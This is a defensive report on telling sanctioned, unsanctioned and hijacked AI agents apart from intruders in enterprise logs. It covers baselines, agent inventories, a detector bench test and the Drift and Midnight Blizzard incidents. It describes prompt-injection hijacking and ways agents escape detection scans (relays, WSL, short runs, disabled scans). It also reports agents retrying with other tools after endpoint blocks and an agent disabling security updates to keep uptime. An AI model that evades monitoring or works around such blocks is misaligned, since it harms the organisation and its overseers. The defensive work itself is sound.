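# Telling legitimate autonomous agents apart from intruders in enterprise telemetry

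## Background: what defenders see and whom they must tell apart

Intrusion detection means finding people who act inside an organisation's computer systems without permission. Defenders seldom watch intruders directly, so they infer who did what from the records that laptops, servers and online services keep. Until recently, the activity in these records came from employees, outsiders, or fixed scripts run by administrators. Companies now also run AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next. Like intruders, these agents open command shells, read credentials, call cloud services and try another route when a control blocks them.

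### Telemetry and the software that searches it

Telemetry means the records that computers, networks and cloud services produce of what happens on them. A company typically collects it from four places.

Endpoint detection software (EDR) runs on laptops and servers (the endpoints), where it watches processes, files and connections and blocks or reports suspicious behaviour. Its records show which program started which other program, with what command, and what files and addresses were involved. Identity servers record the account, origin and outcome of each sign-in, and any change in that account's rights. Cloud providers keep audit logs of customers' calls to create machines, change permissions or read stored data. Firewalls, web proxies and name servers record which machine talked to which address. These network records have a gap that matters for agents. They show an encrypted connection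 to some service but not the program that opened it, as *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out.

Companies log too many events for people to read by eye. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published infrastructure, that produced 415,040 events a day. Companies therefore forward selected records to a security information and event management platform (SIEM), a central system that joins records on shared fields such as account or device and runs detection searches on them. *Priority logs for SIEM/SOAR ingestion*, guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies, ranks endpoint records first, network devices second and cloud platforms eighth, in what the agencies call a loose order. A company whose agents run in the cloud would want to rank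 cloud platforms higher, since those agents leave no records on laptops.

The contents of a single log record are fairly standard. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (2024), from ASD's ACSC, takes its list of fields from a US government memorandum: an accurate time, a device identifier, source and destination addresses and, where appropriate, the user and the command. The list has no field for whether a person typed the command or a program issued it under that person's account, or for why it was issued.

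### Rules and baselines

Detection software searches these records in two ways. The first uses rules. A rule describes a known technique and raises an alert on any event that matches, for example when certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates, downloads a program from the internet. It needs no history of past activity, and it raises the alert no matter who caused the event.

A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of what an account, machine or agent normally does, which software uses to score deviations. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes how to build one for sign-ins. For each user, over a recent period such as the last 14 days, the system counts the applications, network addresses, devices and kinds of request involved in logins, and calculates the share of login attempts that succeeded. It does the same for whole departments, because marketing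 and finance staff use the network differently.

Baselines are useful against intruders who bring no malicious software. Volt Typhoon, a group that has targeted critical infrastructure since mid-2021, relies almost entirely on tools built into Windows, a practice known as living off the land. An administrator might run any of the same commands, so a defender has to notice when an account runs one that it does not usually run. ASD's ACSC and its partners therefore recommend behavioural analysis.

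Both methods produce false alarms, and analysts can read only so many. In Canale's simulation, 29 rules for known-bad patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1%. A system that combined tuned rules with baselines, and treated suspicion of one person, machine or service as evidence about others linked to it, found 65% with one false alarm a day. That is a best case, because the simulated company logs everything and identities match across all its logs. On one real authentication log, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's pipelines caught the staged attacks only once while staying within their limit of ten false alarms a day.

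### What an agent is

For detection, it is useful to define an agent by what the program does. Canale and Soulis call software an agent when it uses a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a shell, the file system or a browser. This definition excludes chatbots, which lack the tools, and nightly backup scripts, which have no model.

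An agent runs a simple loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The program runs it and sends the output back to the model, which replies with the next action, until the model returns a final answer. A few dozen lines of code are enough for this, so an agent need not be a product with a name and an installer. Some agents also start other agents to do parts of a job.

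Agents act through tools, so the telemetry mostly records what the tools do. When a coding agent deletes a file, the endpoint record may show only that a shell deleted it, and the analyst has to trace the chain of parent processes back to the agent.

An agent acts with somebody's permissions. It may have its own account or run under the account of the employee who started it, which is common for coding agents on laptops. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that the second arrangement lets the agent impersonate the user and act with their broad access. The sign-in log then shows the employee, regardless of who or what did the work. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST proposal by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), accordingly lists telling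 agent identities from human ones among the problems to solve.

Whichever account it uses, an agent usually gains access to a service by presenting a token, a digital credential used in place of a password. Many are bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can present and which contain no proof of the holder's identity. Agents carry these tokens across networks and tools, and the tokens often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs.

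Unlike older software, agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent works on. This works because a language model takes in its instructions and that material as the same kind of text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC et al., 2026), written by six agencies from five countries, describes how an attacker can use the text of a phishing email to make an email-monitoring agent download malware, without needing a password or signing in.

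### Five actors and three questions

Five kinds of actor can leave nearly the same traces.

A sanctioned agent is one the organisation knows about and has approved. An unsanctioned agent is one an employee runs without approval, usually with no ill intent. Canale and Soulis describe two typical owners of unsanctioned agents, neither of whom tries to hide the agent: the employee who installs a tool to get more done, often unaware that a policy exists, and the developer who writes a small agent of their own.

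A hijacked agent is a sanctioned agent that follows an attacker's instructions while keeping its own valid credentials. Prompt injection is one way to hijack it. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes attackers exploiting the files that coding agents trust. In a scenario from the six agencies' guidance, an attacker compromises a minor tool in a purchasing agent's workflow, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit log looks legitimate because the agent performed each step under its own name.

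The other two actors are intruders, outside parties who act in the organisation's systems without permission. The first has stolen an agent's credentials and uses them directly, by hand or by script, while the real agent may be idle. ASD's ACSC and its partners attribute this kind of compromise to tokens that are static, shared between agents or poorly protected. The second runs its own agent, which explores the network, picks tools and retries after failures much as a sanctioned agent does.

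Three questions distinguish the five: is it an agent, does it belong to the organization, and is it doing the work it was assigned? Work counts as assigned only if it came from someone authorized to assign it, which includes an employee but not an intruder.

Each of the five actors could produce the same event, such as a program on a Windows laptop reading the passwords saved in the browser. Windows encrypts these passwords for the user's account, and any program running under that account can ask Windows to decrypt them. Password thieves do this routinely, so endpoint products have rules against it, but coding agents do it too. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used a browser automation add-on that called PowerShell, the Windows command shell, to decrypt browser credentials. Sophos judged this almost certainly harmless.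 Rules against credential theft accounted for the largest share of the blocks it saw agents trigger.

| Who reads the saved passwords | Is this an agent? | Is it ours? | Is it doing what it was given to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned agent, testing a web page that needs a login | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unsanctioned agent, running the same test for an employee | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hijacked agent, obeying text hidden in a web page | Yes | Yes | No |
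| Intruder, signed in with an agent's stolen credentials | No | No, though the log carries our agent's name | No |
| Intruder's own agent, collecting passwords | Yes | No | No |

No two rows match, so a defender who could answer all three questions would know which actor was at work. But an intruder with stolen credentials may also use an agent, and the bottom two rows then differ only in the borrowed name in the log. A sanctioned agent can also go wrong with no attacker involved. The six agencies mention that an agent told to maximise uptime might switch off security updates to avoid reboots. The three answers are then the same as for a hijacked agent, and the defender has to investigate to find out which it was.

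The questions also need different evidence. Endpoint records can give some evidence that an agent is present. Telling whether it is ours requires a list of approved agents and credentials that are hard to copy, because, as Canale and Soulis argue, authorisation is a matter of identity and policy and does not show in behaviour. Telling whether it is doing its job requires knowing what the job is. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), who built a detection system for agents at Uber, observe in *ADR* that endpoint detection records a file write but not the prompt that led to it. Their example is an agent that is asked to summarise a support ticket but instead reads the user's SSH keys, which allow remote logins, and makes a web request. The mismatch is plain when the request is recorded alongside these actions, but endpoint records alone show only that a program read a file and opened a connection.

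Investigators can establish that an agent was involved and still be unable to tell whether the activity was legitimate. Elastic, a security software company, investigated a Mac on which, on 23 July 2026, shells running under Claude Code sent a username and password to a temporary public web address, opened a tunnel exposing a program on the laptop to the internet, and installed a background job to keep the tunnel alive. Intruders maintain access this way, but a developer might also do this to reach their own dashboard from elsewhere. Elastic established that an agent was involved but left both explanations open.

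### Why agents strain baselines

Baselines of human behaviour were already hard to maintain. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) notes that each user's normal behaviour shifts over time, so analysts must keep retuning the models. It also notes that both rules and learned models still flag far more harmless activity than analysts can review. Agents make this worse because they do more, act faster and take more varied routes.

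Uber's system handles more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, from a deployment that has reached over 7,200 machines. Nearly all of that activity is harmless, so even a low false-positive rate (the share of harmless events or sessions that a detector flags) can fill the analysts' day. Volume also distorts the baseline when an agent shares an employee's account. Suppose an employee who opens 50 files a day starts using an agent that opens 5,000. If the baseline covers the previous 14 days, the account looks alarming at first, but after two weeks 5,000 is normal, and an intruder who copies 3,000 files through the same account no longer stands out.

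Autonomous agents don't fit the human limits built into these baselines, such as needing sleep and signing in from one place at a time. The logging guide from ASD's ACSC lists signs of anomalous behaviour, including logins at unusual hours, simultaneous sign-ins from distant places, many access attempts, large downloads and unusual scripts. An agent could show all of these if it works overnight from a cloud data centre, under the account of someone whose laptop is in another city. The guide says that any of these signs may be legitimate and that a person has to investigate, but a fast agent can take many more steps before anyone does.

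A script that copies a database each night makes the same calls in the same order, so a defender can treat any new call as suspect. An agent, by contrast, chooses its steps anew on each run. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 short office tasks, ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools scored 0.87 across repeated runs, and the details passed to those tools (search terms, dates, message text) scored 0.69. For vague tasks, the second score fell to 0.52.

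These were older models on jobs of two or three steps, and real systems add failures and changing data, so the numbers are a rough guide at best. The split between order and detail matters more. Many coding agents work mostly through the shell, so their tool sequence can be perfectly steady (shell, shell, shell) while everything a defender cares about is in the commands, and that kind of detail varied most in Yagubyan's runs.

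An agent's behaviour varies even more when something blocks it. In one of Sophos's cases, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was trying to download the Python installer from its official site. Endpoint protection blocked certutil several times, and three seconds after another block the agent tried bitsadmin, a different Windows download tool that intruders also favour. Switching tools after a block used to be good evidence of a person at the keyboard, since a simple script would have stopped or repeated itself. A baseline loose enough to allow this switch by Codex will also allow it by an intruder using Codex's account.

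## Finding out which agents are running

An analyst can't judge whether Codex is behaving normally on a laptop without knowing that it is there and that its user is allowed to run it. Otherwise, the analyst can't tell a colleague's unapproved agent from an intruder's tool. An inventory that lists each agent with its user resolves the ordinary cases, because the analyst can ask that person.

Existing lists of agents can be badly incomplete. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reports that a Fortune 500 company that had approved 300 agents found 18,000 on its endpoints after switching on an agent-discovery feature from CrowdStrike, a security vendor. The 18,000 figure comes from the keynote at which CrowdStrike launched the product, and CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 agents were shadow AI (unsanctioned AI). The total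 also depends on what a product counts as one agent. Microsoft's Defender, an endpoint detection product, counts one per combination of user, device and agent type, so it lists Claude Code running in 15 project folders on one laptop as a single agent, while a product that counted folders would list 15.

Agents also make the list go out of date faster, because they create software themselves. An agent can write a script, schedule it, or install an MCP server, a program that offers agents further tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Canale and Soulis put this into a simple model. Let X(t) be the number of unapproved scripts, servers and automations in month t, and A(t) the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of these employees adds ρ items a month, and the company retires a share δ of the stock. A share φ of the stock is itself agentic and produces new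 items at a rate σ. Then:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

If σφ is smaller than δ, the stock levels off, and if it is larger, the stock grows exponentially. With the paper's illustrative values, raising the retirement rate δ from 5% to 15% a month stops the exponential growth, and the stock levels off at ten items per employee. Nobody has measured σ, so the model can't forecast anything for a real company. But δ depends on discovery, because a company can deliberately retire only what it has found.

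### Behaviour and identity

One way to find unlisted agents is to look for programs that hold a connection to a remote service and run commands between messages, as agents do. Canale and Soulis argue that this is not enough. They begin by dividing the evidence into two kinds.

Identity covers any string that names software or a service, such as a product's install path, a publisher's signature, a package name, a host name or a range of network addresses. Behaviour covers everything else a detector can observe, including process lineage (which program started which), file activity, and the number, duration, timing and volume of connections. Generic names such as python.exe count as behaviour because they show the kind of program but not the specific product.

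A program's footprint consists of its behaviour and its identity. Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same behaviour but different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour must return the same answer for both. If one twin is an agent and the other is not, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the other program.

The paper calls this statement trivial, and it is, but the argument matters because twins are easy to produce. If a script that polls a model provider over a lasting connection and pipes commands into an open shell is pointed at PyPI, the public index of Python packages, instead, it becomes an ordinary automation script with the same process tree and pattern of connections. Real office software seldom matches an agent this exactly, but much of it comes close. For example, npm install, which JavaScript developers use constantly, downloads packages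 over an encrypted connection and runs their install scripts through a Windows shell.

Canale and Soulis concede a limit to the argument. A language model's reply arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent's next command tends to follow the end of that stream. Both patterns are behavioural under their definition. A detector that used such timing and volume features might separate real agents from real automation, but Canale and Soulis did not test one.

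Research on encrypted traffic suggests that these features are informative. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) inferred which model was answering, and which task a group of agents was performing, from the size, direction, timing and bursts of encrypted packets. Rewording the prompts weakened each model's signature but did not remove it. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents. Canale and Soulis report that its method names the agent behind a traffic trace with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 means no misses and no false matches. However, naming an agent is a different task from telling one apart from a build script, and an observer on the network gets only a probability. The twin argument therefore shows that detectors fail if they look only at process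 trees and the presence of connections, but whether detectors that use more detailed data would also fail remains an open question.

On a Windows laptop, a detector can often look up the remote service instead of inferring it, because Windows keeps a table of which program holds each connection. Knowing the service is not enough to identify an agent, since a chat window and an agent may connect to the same model. Canale and Soulis therefore require that the process connects to a model service and also has a shell or interpreter among its child or grandchild processes.

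### Six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis sort the traces an agent can leave on a Windows machine into six layers. On one workstation, they compared Claude Code with a short homemade Python script that connects to the same provider and runs shell commands.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | File names, install paths, signatures | claude.exe, known by its install path | Only python.exe |
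| Runtime structure | Parent and child processes, command lines, loaded modules | Runs cmd.exe and PowerShell | Runs cmd.exe |
| Network | Connections and the service at the other end | Connected to Anthropic's address range | Connected to Anthropic's address range |
| Installation | Installed programs, extensions, packages | Editor extension, npm package, launcher script | Nothing |
| Configuration and state | Settings folders, MCP server definitions, redirected model addresses | Configuration and data folders | Nothing |
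| History | Execution traces kept by Windows, dates of history folders | Recent activity in its project folder | Nothing |

The script leaves two traces, a connection and a shell, and both disappear when it stops. A software inventory reads the identity and installation layers, so it lists Claude Code but never the script. If an intruder brought their own small agent, it would look like the script.

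Much therefore depends on the network layer, where identification is harder than it appears in the table. The Windows connection table lists numeric addresses but no names. Agent Detector, the open-source tool that Canale and Soulis built, finds the names using a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for model services and related hosts. Anthropic publishes an address range reserved for its API, so any connection to that range identifies the service. Other providers use a content-delivery network (CDN), whose addresses also serve unrelated websites. For these, the tool checks the DNS cache, where Windows keeps recent name lookups for a few minutes, to see whether a known model service recently resolved to that address. The tool assigns low confidence to a cache match and counts the program as an agent only if it also runs a shell.

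### The bench test

Canale and Soulis compared kinds of evidence by running 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads five times each on a single workstation. A typical synthetic agent polled a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key, so no model ever answered, and sent a harmless command to an open shell each time. The components were AI software that does not act on its own, such as an MCP server with no agent using it. Three of the benign workloads were exact copies of agents, except that they contacted package indexes and a Microsoft business API. Five were developer chores such as cloning a code repository or building a program. The last was a loop of git commands in a shell that had inherited a setting meant for AI tools.

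The four detectors tested were a signature rule, two behavioural rules and Agent Detector. The signature rule compared the names of running programs with the catalogue. The narrower behavioural rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an outbound connection on port 443 (the usual port for encrypted web traffic) and a shell among its child or grandchild processes. The broader rule applied the same test to every process.

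| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 | AI components flagged, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule, interpreters only | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behavioural rule, any process | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

These counts are from scans run with an ordinary user's rights, and they include only detections that occurred in most of the five runs. The signature rule could not detect any of the synthetic agents because none had a product name, but it did find the real AI tools on the same machine.

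Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and npm install. Both missed an agent that used a model running on the laptop, which needs no outside connection, and another that controlled a browser without ever opening a shell. Among the workstation's everyday software, the broader rule correctly flagged Claude Code, but for the same reason it also flagged the VS Code editor and the Windows desktop shell. A company that deployed the broader rule would get alerts from every developer's machine all day.

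Agent Detector's perfect score should carry less weight because the authors corrected two of its rules after seeing the bench results. An early version flagged the git loop because it treated any process with the inherited setting as connected to a model. The next version required an actual connection, but it found none of the four agents behind CDNs. The authors first blamed missing privileges, but a run with administrator rights showed the same gap, and they traced it to how the tool looked up entries in the DNS cache. Five of the 21 cases in the two main columns therefore helped shape the tool before they were used to score it.

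The sample is also small. Even if all 12 detections are counted, the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents found is 74% to 100%. Two of the 12 detections occurred in only three of five runs, and with administrator rights the tool found 11 agents. I would not use these numbers to choose between products, but they show which kind of evidence fails on which kind of agent.

### How time defeats a scan

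The bench scanned each agent within seconds of its start, while its connection and shell were open and the DNS cache still held the provider's name. In production the tool scans once an hour, so Canale and Soulis ran two more experiments on timing.

The first test used an agent that behaves more like a real one. It called the model every ten seconds, closed the connection five seconds after each call, and opened a short-lived shell for each command. The tool scanned it 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes. The agent had a connection open during 18 scans, and the tool reported it in 15 of the 40 scans, or 38% (95% confidence interval 23% to 54%). All 15 detections relied on Anthropic's reserved address range. The agent had a connection and a live shell at the same time in only 4 scans, so the tool would catch the same agent behind a CDN in about one scan in ten.

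The second experiment tested agents that keep one connection open. Such an agent never looks up the provider's name again, so the tool can't identify the service once the name's entry in the DNS cache expires. In each of three repetitions, one agent connected to each of four CDN-hosted providers for six minutes while the tool scanned every 15 seconds. All twelve agents stayed connected to the end, but the tool identified the provider in only 168 of the 288 scans, and in none after 295 seconds. OpenAI's DNS entries last at most 60 seconds, and in one repetition the tool never identified the connection to OpenAI. An hourly scan will usually miss an agent of this kind.

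Three other cases escaped Agent Detector completely:

- One agent reached its model through a relay, a server that forwards requests under its own domain name. The script contained the relay's address, the catalogue did not, and nothing else identified the service. Both behavioural rules flagged this agent, as they would flag its harmless twin.
- Another ran for five seconds and had finished before the scan. Windows recorded that python.exe had run, which is true of many programs.
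- The third ran inside WSL 2, the Windows feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine. Its processes and connections do not appear in the Windows tables, and all four detectors missed it.

### Building and keeping the inventory

No single source covers all of these agents, so a company has to combine several. Packaged agents are the easiest to find, because endpoint products now look for them. Microsoft says Defender discovers more than 20 supported agents and records details such as the user, the related processes, the connected MCP servers and whether the agent approves its own actions. However, the list of supported agents is fixed and does not include home-made scripts.

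Continuous endpoint logs are the best candidate for finding scripts. Canale and Soulis suggest searching them for a process that looked up the name of a model service and then started a shell. Sysmon, Microsoft's system-logging tool, can record both events and the process responsible. Canale and Soulis did not evaluate this search, but it does not depend on the DNS cache and could catch the five-second agent. It would still miss an agent that connects through an unknown relay.

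Network traffic can also reveal agents. Microsoft's Global Secure Access, which routes a company's internet traffic through an inspection service, can attribute an agent's traffic to a user, device and process if the laptop runs its client and the company lets it decrypt the traffic. It labels an agent "managed" if the agent appears in Microsoft's identity register and "shadow" otherwise, so a legitimate agent that nobody registered will be labeled "shadow".

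Agents that run entirely in the cloud leave no trace on laptops, so the company has to get records of them from the platforms that host them. Microsoft shows cloud and local agents on one inventory page and takes repeated snapshots of each agent, so an investigator can check what the inventory held on the day of an incident. Credentials belong in the inventory too. In NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues urge organisations to list models, agents, keys, datasets, and AI integrations with their permissions, according to the National Law Review.

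#### How often to scan

Agent Detector took 154 milliseconds per scan and, run hourly, would use less than ten seconds of processor time per laptop per day. How much it finds depends on how long agents work. If each scan has an independent 38% chance of catching the intermittent agent, all eight scans in an eight-hour day of continuous work would miss it about 2% of the time. If the chance is one in ten, the rate for an agent behind a CDN, all eight would miss it 43% of the time.

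Even frequent scans miss most very short runs. An hourly scan has roughly a one-in-700 chance of catching a five-second script, and a scan every minute has only a one-in-twelve chance. It is reasonable to scan hourly for configuration and installed tools and to use continuous logs for short-lived activity. The scans should start at irregular minutes. In the bench, the tool's regular scans kept falling at the same point in the intermittent agent's cycle, so it caught the agent in three of five runs at one privilege level and in none at the other.

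The catalogue also needs regular updating, because service addresses and product names change monthly. Canale and Soulis found that a settings folder they had treated as a trace of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent now also belonged to a component of VS Code. Their tool had been reporting the folder as a leftover of the Copilot agent, which was not on the machine.

#### What to record

Discovery tools can fill in the technical details in an agent's entry: its type, user and device, the account it runs under, how it connects to a model, which tools it is connected to, and when it was first and last active. Microsoft displays several of these details for unapproved agents, along with the number of devices and users and the volume of traffic (Microsoft, 2026). Andrew Obadiaru, head of security at the testing firm Cobalt, told Columbus that the first step is to identify the agents and map them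 to their effective permissions.

People have to supply the other half. Each entry needs a named owner, a purpose, an approver and a review date. The purpose should be specific enough for an analyst to check activity against it, such as "Runs the test suite for the payments code and needs no customer data" rather than "coding assistant".

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice and asks them to acknowledge the company's AI policy. A company could also ask then who owns the agent and what it is for. The company should confirm the answers through another source, because any program running under the user's account, including an intruder's, can forge the acknowledgement record.

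An agent registry should have separate fields for whether an agent has been discovered and whether it has been approved. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that is missing from it. In a CrowdStrike demonstration that Columbus describes, the product discovered an engineer's agent and registered it with an identity service without human involvement. If a company treated that registration as approval, an intruder's agent could be approved just because the product had discovered it.

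The comparison turns up agents that are running but unlisted, and somebody should contact their users. It also turns up listed agents that no longer run. The company should withdraw their credentials before somebody else finds them.

The hourly findings in an agent inventory also form a timeline of when each employee works with an agent, so the company has to decide how long to keep them and who may search them. In France, employers must tell staff about such monitoring beforehand, and those with at least 50 employees must first consult the works council.

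### Intruders who hide

Canale and Soulis designed their tool to find agents that employees make no effort to conceal, and they accept that a determined user with administrator rights can evade it. Such a user, or an intruder with the same rights, can run an agent in a virtual machine, send its traffic through an innocuous-looking domain, or switch off the scan. Switching off the scan is noticeable because the tool writes a summary after every scan, and the machine stops producing them. But an empty scan result is weak evidence that no agent is present.

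An intruder can also hide behind an existing inventory entry. Suppose an employee is approved to use Claude Code, and an intruder who controls the employee's account starts a second copy on the same laptop. The user, device and agent type are the same, so an inventory that counts the way Defender does adds no new row. Someone checking the inventory would find the employee's entry and could wrongly conclude that the intruder's copy is legitimate.

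An intruder's agent can run on a rented server outside the company and send only its commands and login attempts to the company's machines. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) studies what an attacking agent leaves behind in this case, such as the usernames and passwords it tries and the details it fills in when it requests a web page. These traces vary with the model and the program that drives it, so a defender may be able to infer both. That would help to establish that an agent is involved, but it would not reveal who is running it, and the company's own staff may well use the same model.

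## What service accounts and cloud workloads have taught

Each agent in the inventory works under some account, and a defender needs to know what to expect of that account. Companies have dealt with this problem for decades, because backup jobs, web servers and links between online services also sign in with nobody present. Such software should be easier to watch than people, but companies have often managed its accounts badly, and intruders have taken advantage.

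### Accounts that belong to software

A machine identity belongs to software rather than a person. The most common kind is the service account, which a program signs in to with a name and a password or key, much as an employee would. On a cloud platform, a server can instead work under a role, which is a named set of permissions. The platform gives the server temporary credentials for its role and keeps renewing them, so nobody has to store a password on the machine.

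Access grants let one online service act inside another, as when a chat tool on a company's website looks up customers in its sales database. *The Current Landscape of OAuth Attacks* (Kaleli, Marty and colleagues, 2026) explains that before such grants existed, people had to give one application their password for another. OAuth, an open standard, replaced the password with tokens. A user or administrator approves a list of permissions, and the service receives an access token, which expires, and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without further approval. Because the service receives these tokens after the user has signed in, a stolen token gets past multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone) and keeps working after the user changes their password.

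A well-kept machine identity hardly needs a statistical baseline, because a defender can write down what it does. A backup account, for example, might connect from one server between two and three in the morning and read four databases. Unlike an employee, it doesn't change locations or devices. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) makes the same point about access grants: software that presents a token usually connects from a fairly fixed range of addresses, so access from anywhere else stands out.

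### How the accounts went bad

Few companies keep all their machine identities in that condition. A common fault is letting several programs share one account. The log then doesn't show which program acted, and an administrator who changes the password must update every program at once or break something, so the password stays the same for years.

Permissions tend to grow for a similar reason. Broad rights make a new program work on the first try, and nobody wants to work out later which of them it needs. For example, Microsoft's Exchange mail system has a permission that lets a program, such as a video-conferencing service, act as a user. If an administrator sets it up carelessly, the program can open every mailbox in the company.

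A service account can remain after the person who set it up leaves. Okta describes intruders signing in through the "ghosts of past service accounts", which often had no clear owner and were less likely to fall under rules requiring strong passwords or a second factor.

NIST attributes many serious incidents to the loss and misuse of long-lived tokens, and warns that companies are now repeating the pattern with agents. It gives no figures for how common these faults are, though some numbers are available from individual incidents. The largest recent incident involved an AI agent's access grants.

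### The stolen Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, connected it to customers' Salesforce accounts, where many companies keep sales and support records. In August 2025 an intruder used Drift's tokens to export those records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google's threat researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

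According to Salesloft's security notices page, the *Trust Center*, the intruder first had access to the company's GitHub account, from March to June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations. In September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, an advisory by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) of Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant, dates the use of the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published what it later found in its logs, with times given to the second in UTC.

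| August 2025 | What the intruder did in Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Signed in with the Drift credential and, one second later, listed every type of record |
| 13th | Looked up the structure of support cases and ran a broad query on them |
| 14th | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handle cases, and checked the limits on automated requests |
| 16th | Counted the support cases |
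| 17th, 11:11 | Signed in from a new address, exported the text of the cases in under four minutes, then deleted the export job |

The requests should have looked wrong for Drift because they came from addresses it did not use and from software that identified itself by names such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". Yet Cloudflare learned of the theft only on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. Salesloft had revoked the tokens three days earlier, but Cloudflare had no reason to connect the revocation with its own systems.

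The credential was valid, so there was no guessed password or failed login to notice. The traffic ran between two outside services, and Cloudflare says logs of such traffic can be hard to capture. It believes the intruder checked the request limits to stay below them. Deleting the export job removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

Okta, which sells identity management software, also used Drift, and the intruder tried a stolen token there too. The attempts failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from Drift's declared addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this restriction the single most important control. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that the logs showed a "short burst of attempts" from outside the permitted range. Okta looked for them only after researchers had issued warnings,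 so the restriction blocked the attack before anyone at the company noticed it. An alert on refused attempts could have warned Okta, and perhaps other customers, earlier.

Other customers could have set the same restriction, since Salesloft had published Drift's addresses before the attack. Many companies don't restrict addresses, CyberScoop explains, because somebody must get the ranges from every supplier and enter them by hand. The list also has to be exact. One of the two addresses the intruder used against Cloudflare belonged to AWS, which also hosted Drift, so a rule that accepted any AWS address would have let the intruder in.

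A similar theft followed that autumn through Gainsight, another service that connects to Salesforce. Recorded Future's *The Salesforce-Gainsight Security Incident* reports that Salesforce itself detected this one, on 19 November, because requests were arriving from addresses not on the permitted list.

An address restriction stops an intruder who steals a token and uses it from an address that isn't permitted. But the Drift intruder had been inside Drift's own cloud environment. Requests sent from there might have come from permitted addresses, and Okta's restriction would then have allowed them.

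### Microsoft's old test application

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected intruders in its corporate email. Microsoft (2024) identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group got in through a test environment.

The intruders first guessed the password of an old test account that had no second factor. They tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts, too slowly to trigger a lockout. In the test environment they found an old OAuth application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They created more applications and a new user account to approve them. Then they used the old test application to give the new ones a role called full_access_as_app, which gives access to mailboxes. From then on, they read mail as applications and no longer needed the test account.

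The usual search for known bad IP addresses was of little use because the group sent its traffic through residential proxies. These are networks of home internet connections that ordinary customers also use, and the addresses changed constantly. Microsoft's investigators found the activity by reviewing the logs of Exchange Web Services, the interface programs use to read mailboxes, and using what they already knew about the group's methods.

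Microsoft notes that the same proxies make an intruder more likely to set off alerts that compare a sign-in with the account's own history, because the group couldn't control how varied its addresses looked. Together with the Drift case, this suggests that defenders should list the places where a machine identity belongs, because a list of places where intruders have been goes out of date too quickly.

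The applications' permissions changed before the applications read any mail. One detection rule that Microsoft recommends raises an alert when an application receives the full_access_as_app permission, and another when a user grants lasting access to an application that the company has not seen before. A third flags an application that makes many more mail requests within days of receiving a new password or certificate. None of these rules depends on the intruder's address.

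The old application also shows why machine identities need owners. Microsoft advises companies to look most closely at the privileges of identities that are unknown or no longer in use. An owner who had to justify the test application every year would probably have been asked why it could reach corporate systems.

### A server's credentials turning up elsewhere

Amazon GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, has a rule for credentials used away from the server they were made for. When a company starts a virtual server under a role, AWS creates temporary credentials exclusively for that server. An intruder who breaks into the server can copy them and use them from another machine until they expire. AWS has a record of which server it issued the credentials to and which address they are being used from. If that address is outside AWS, GuardDuty raises a high-severity alert.

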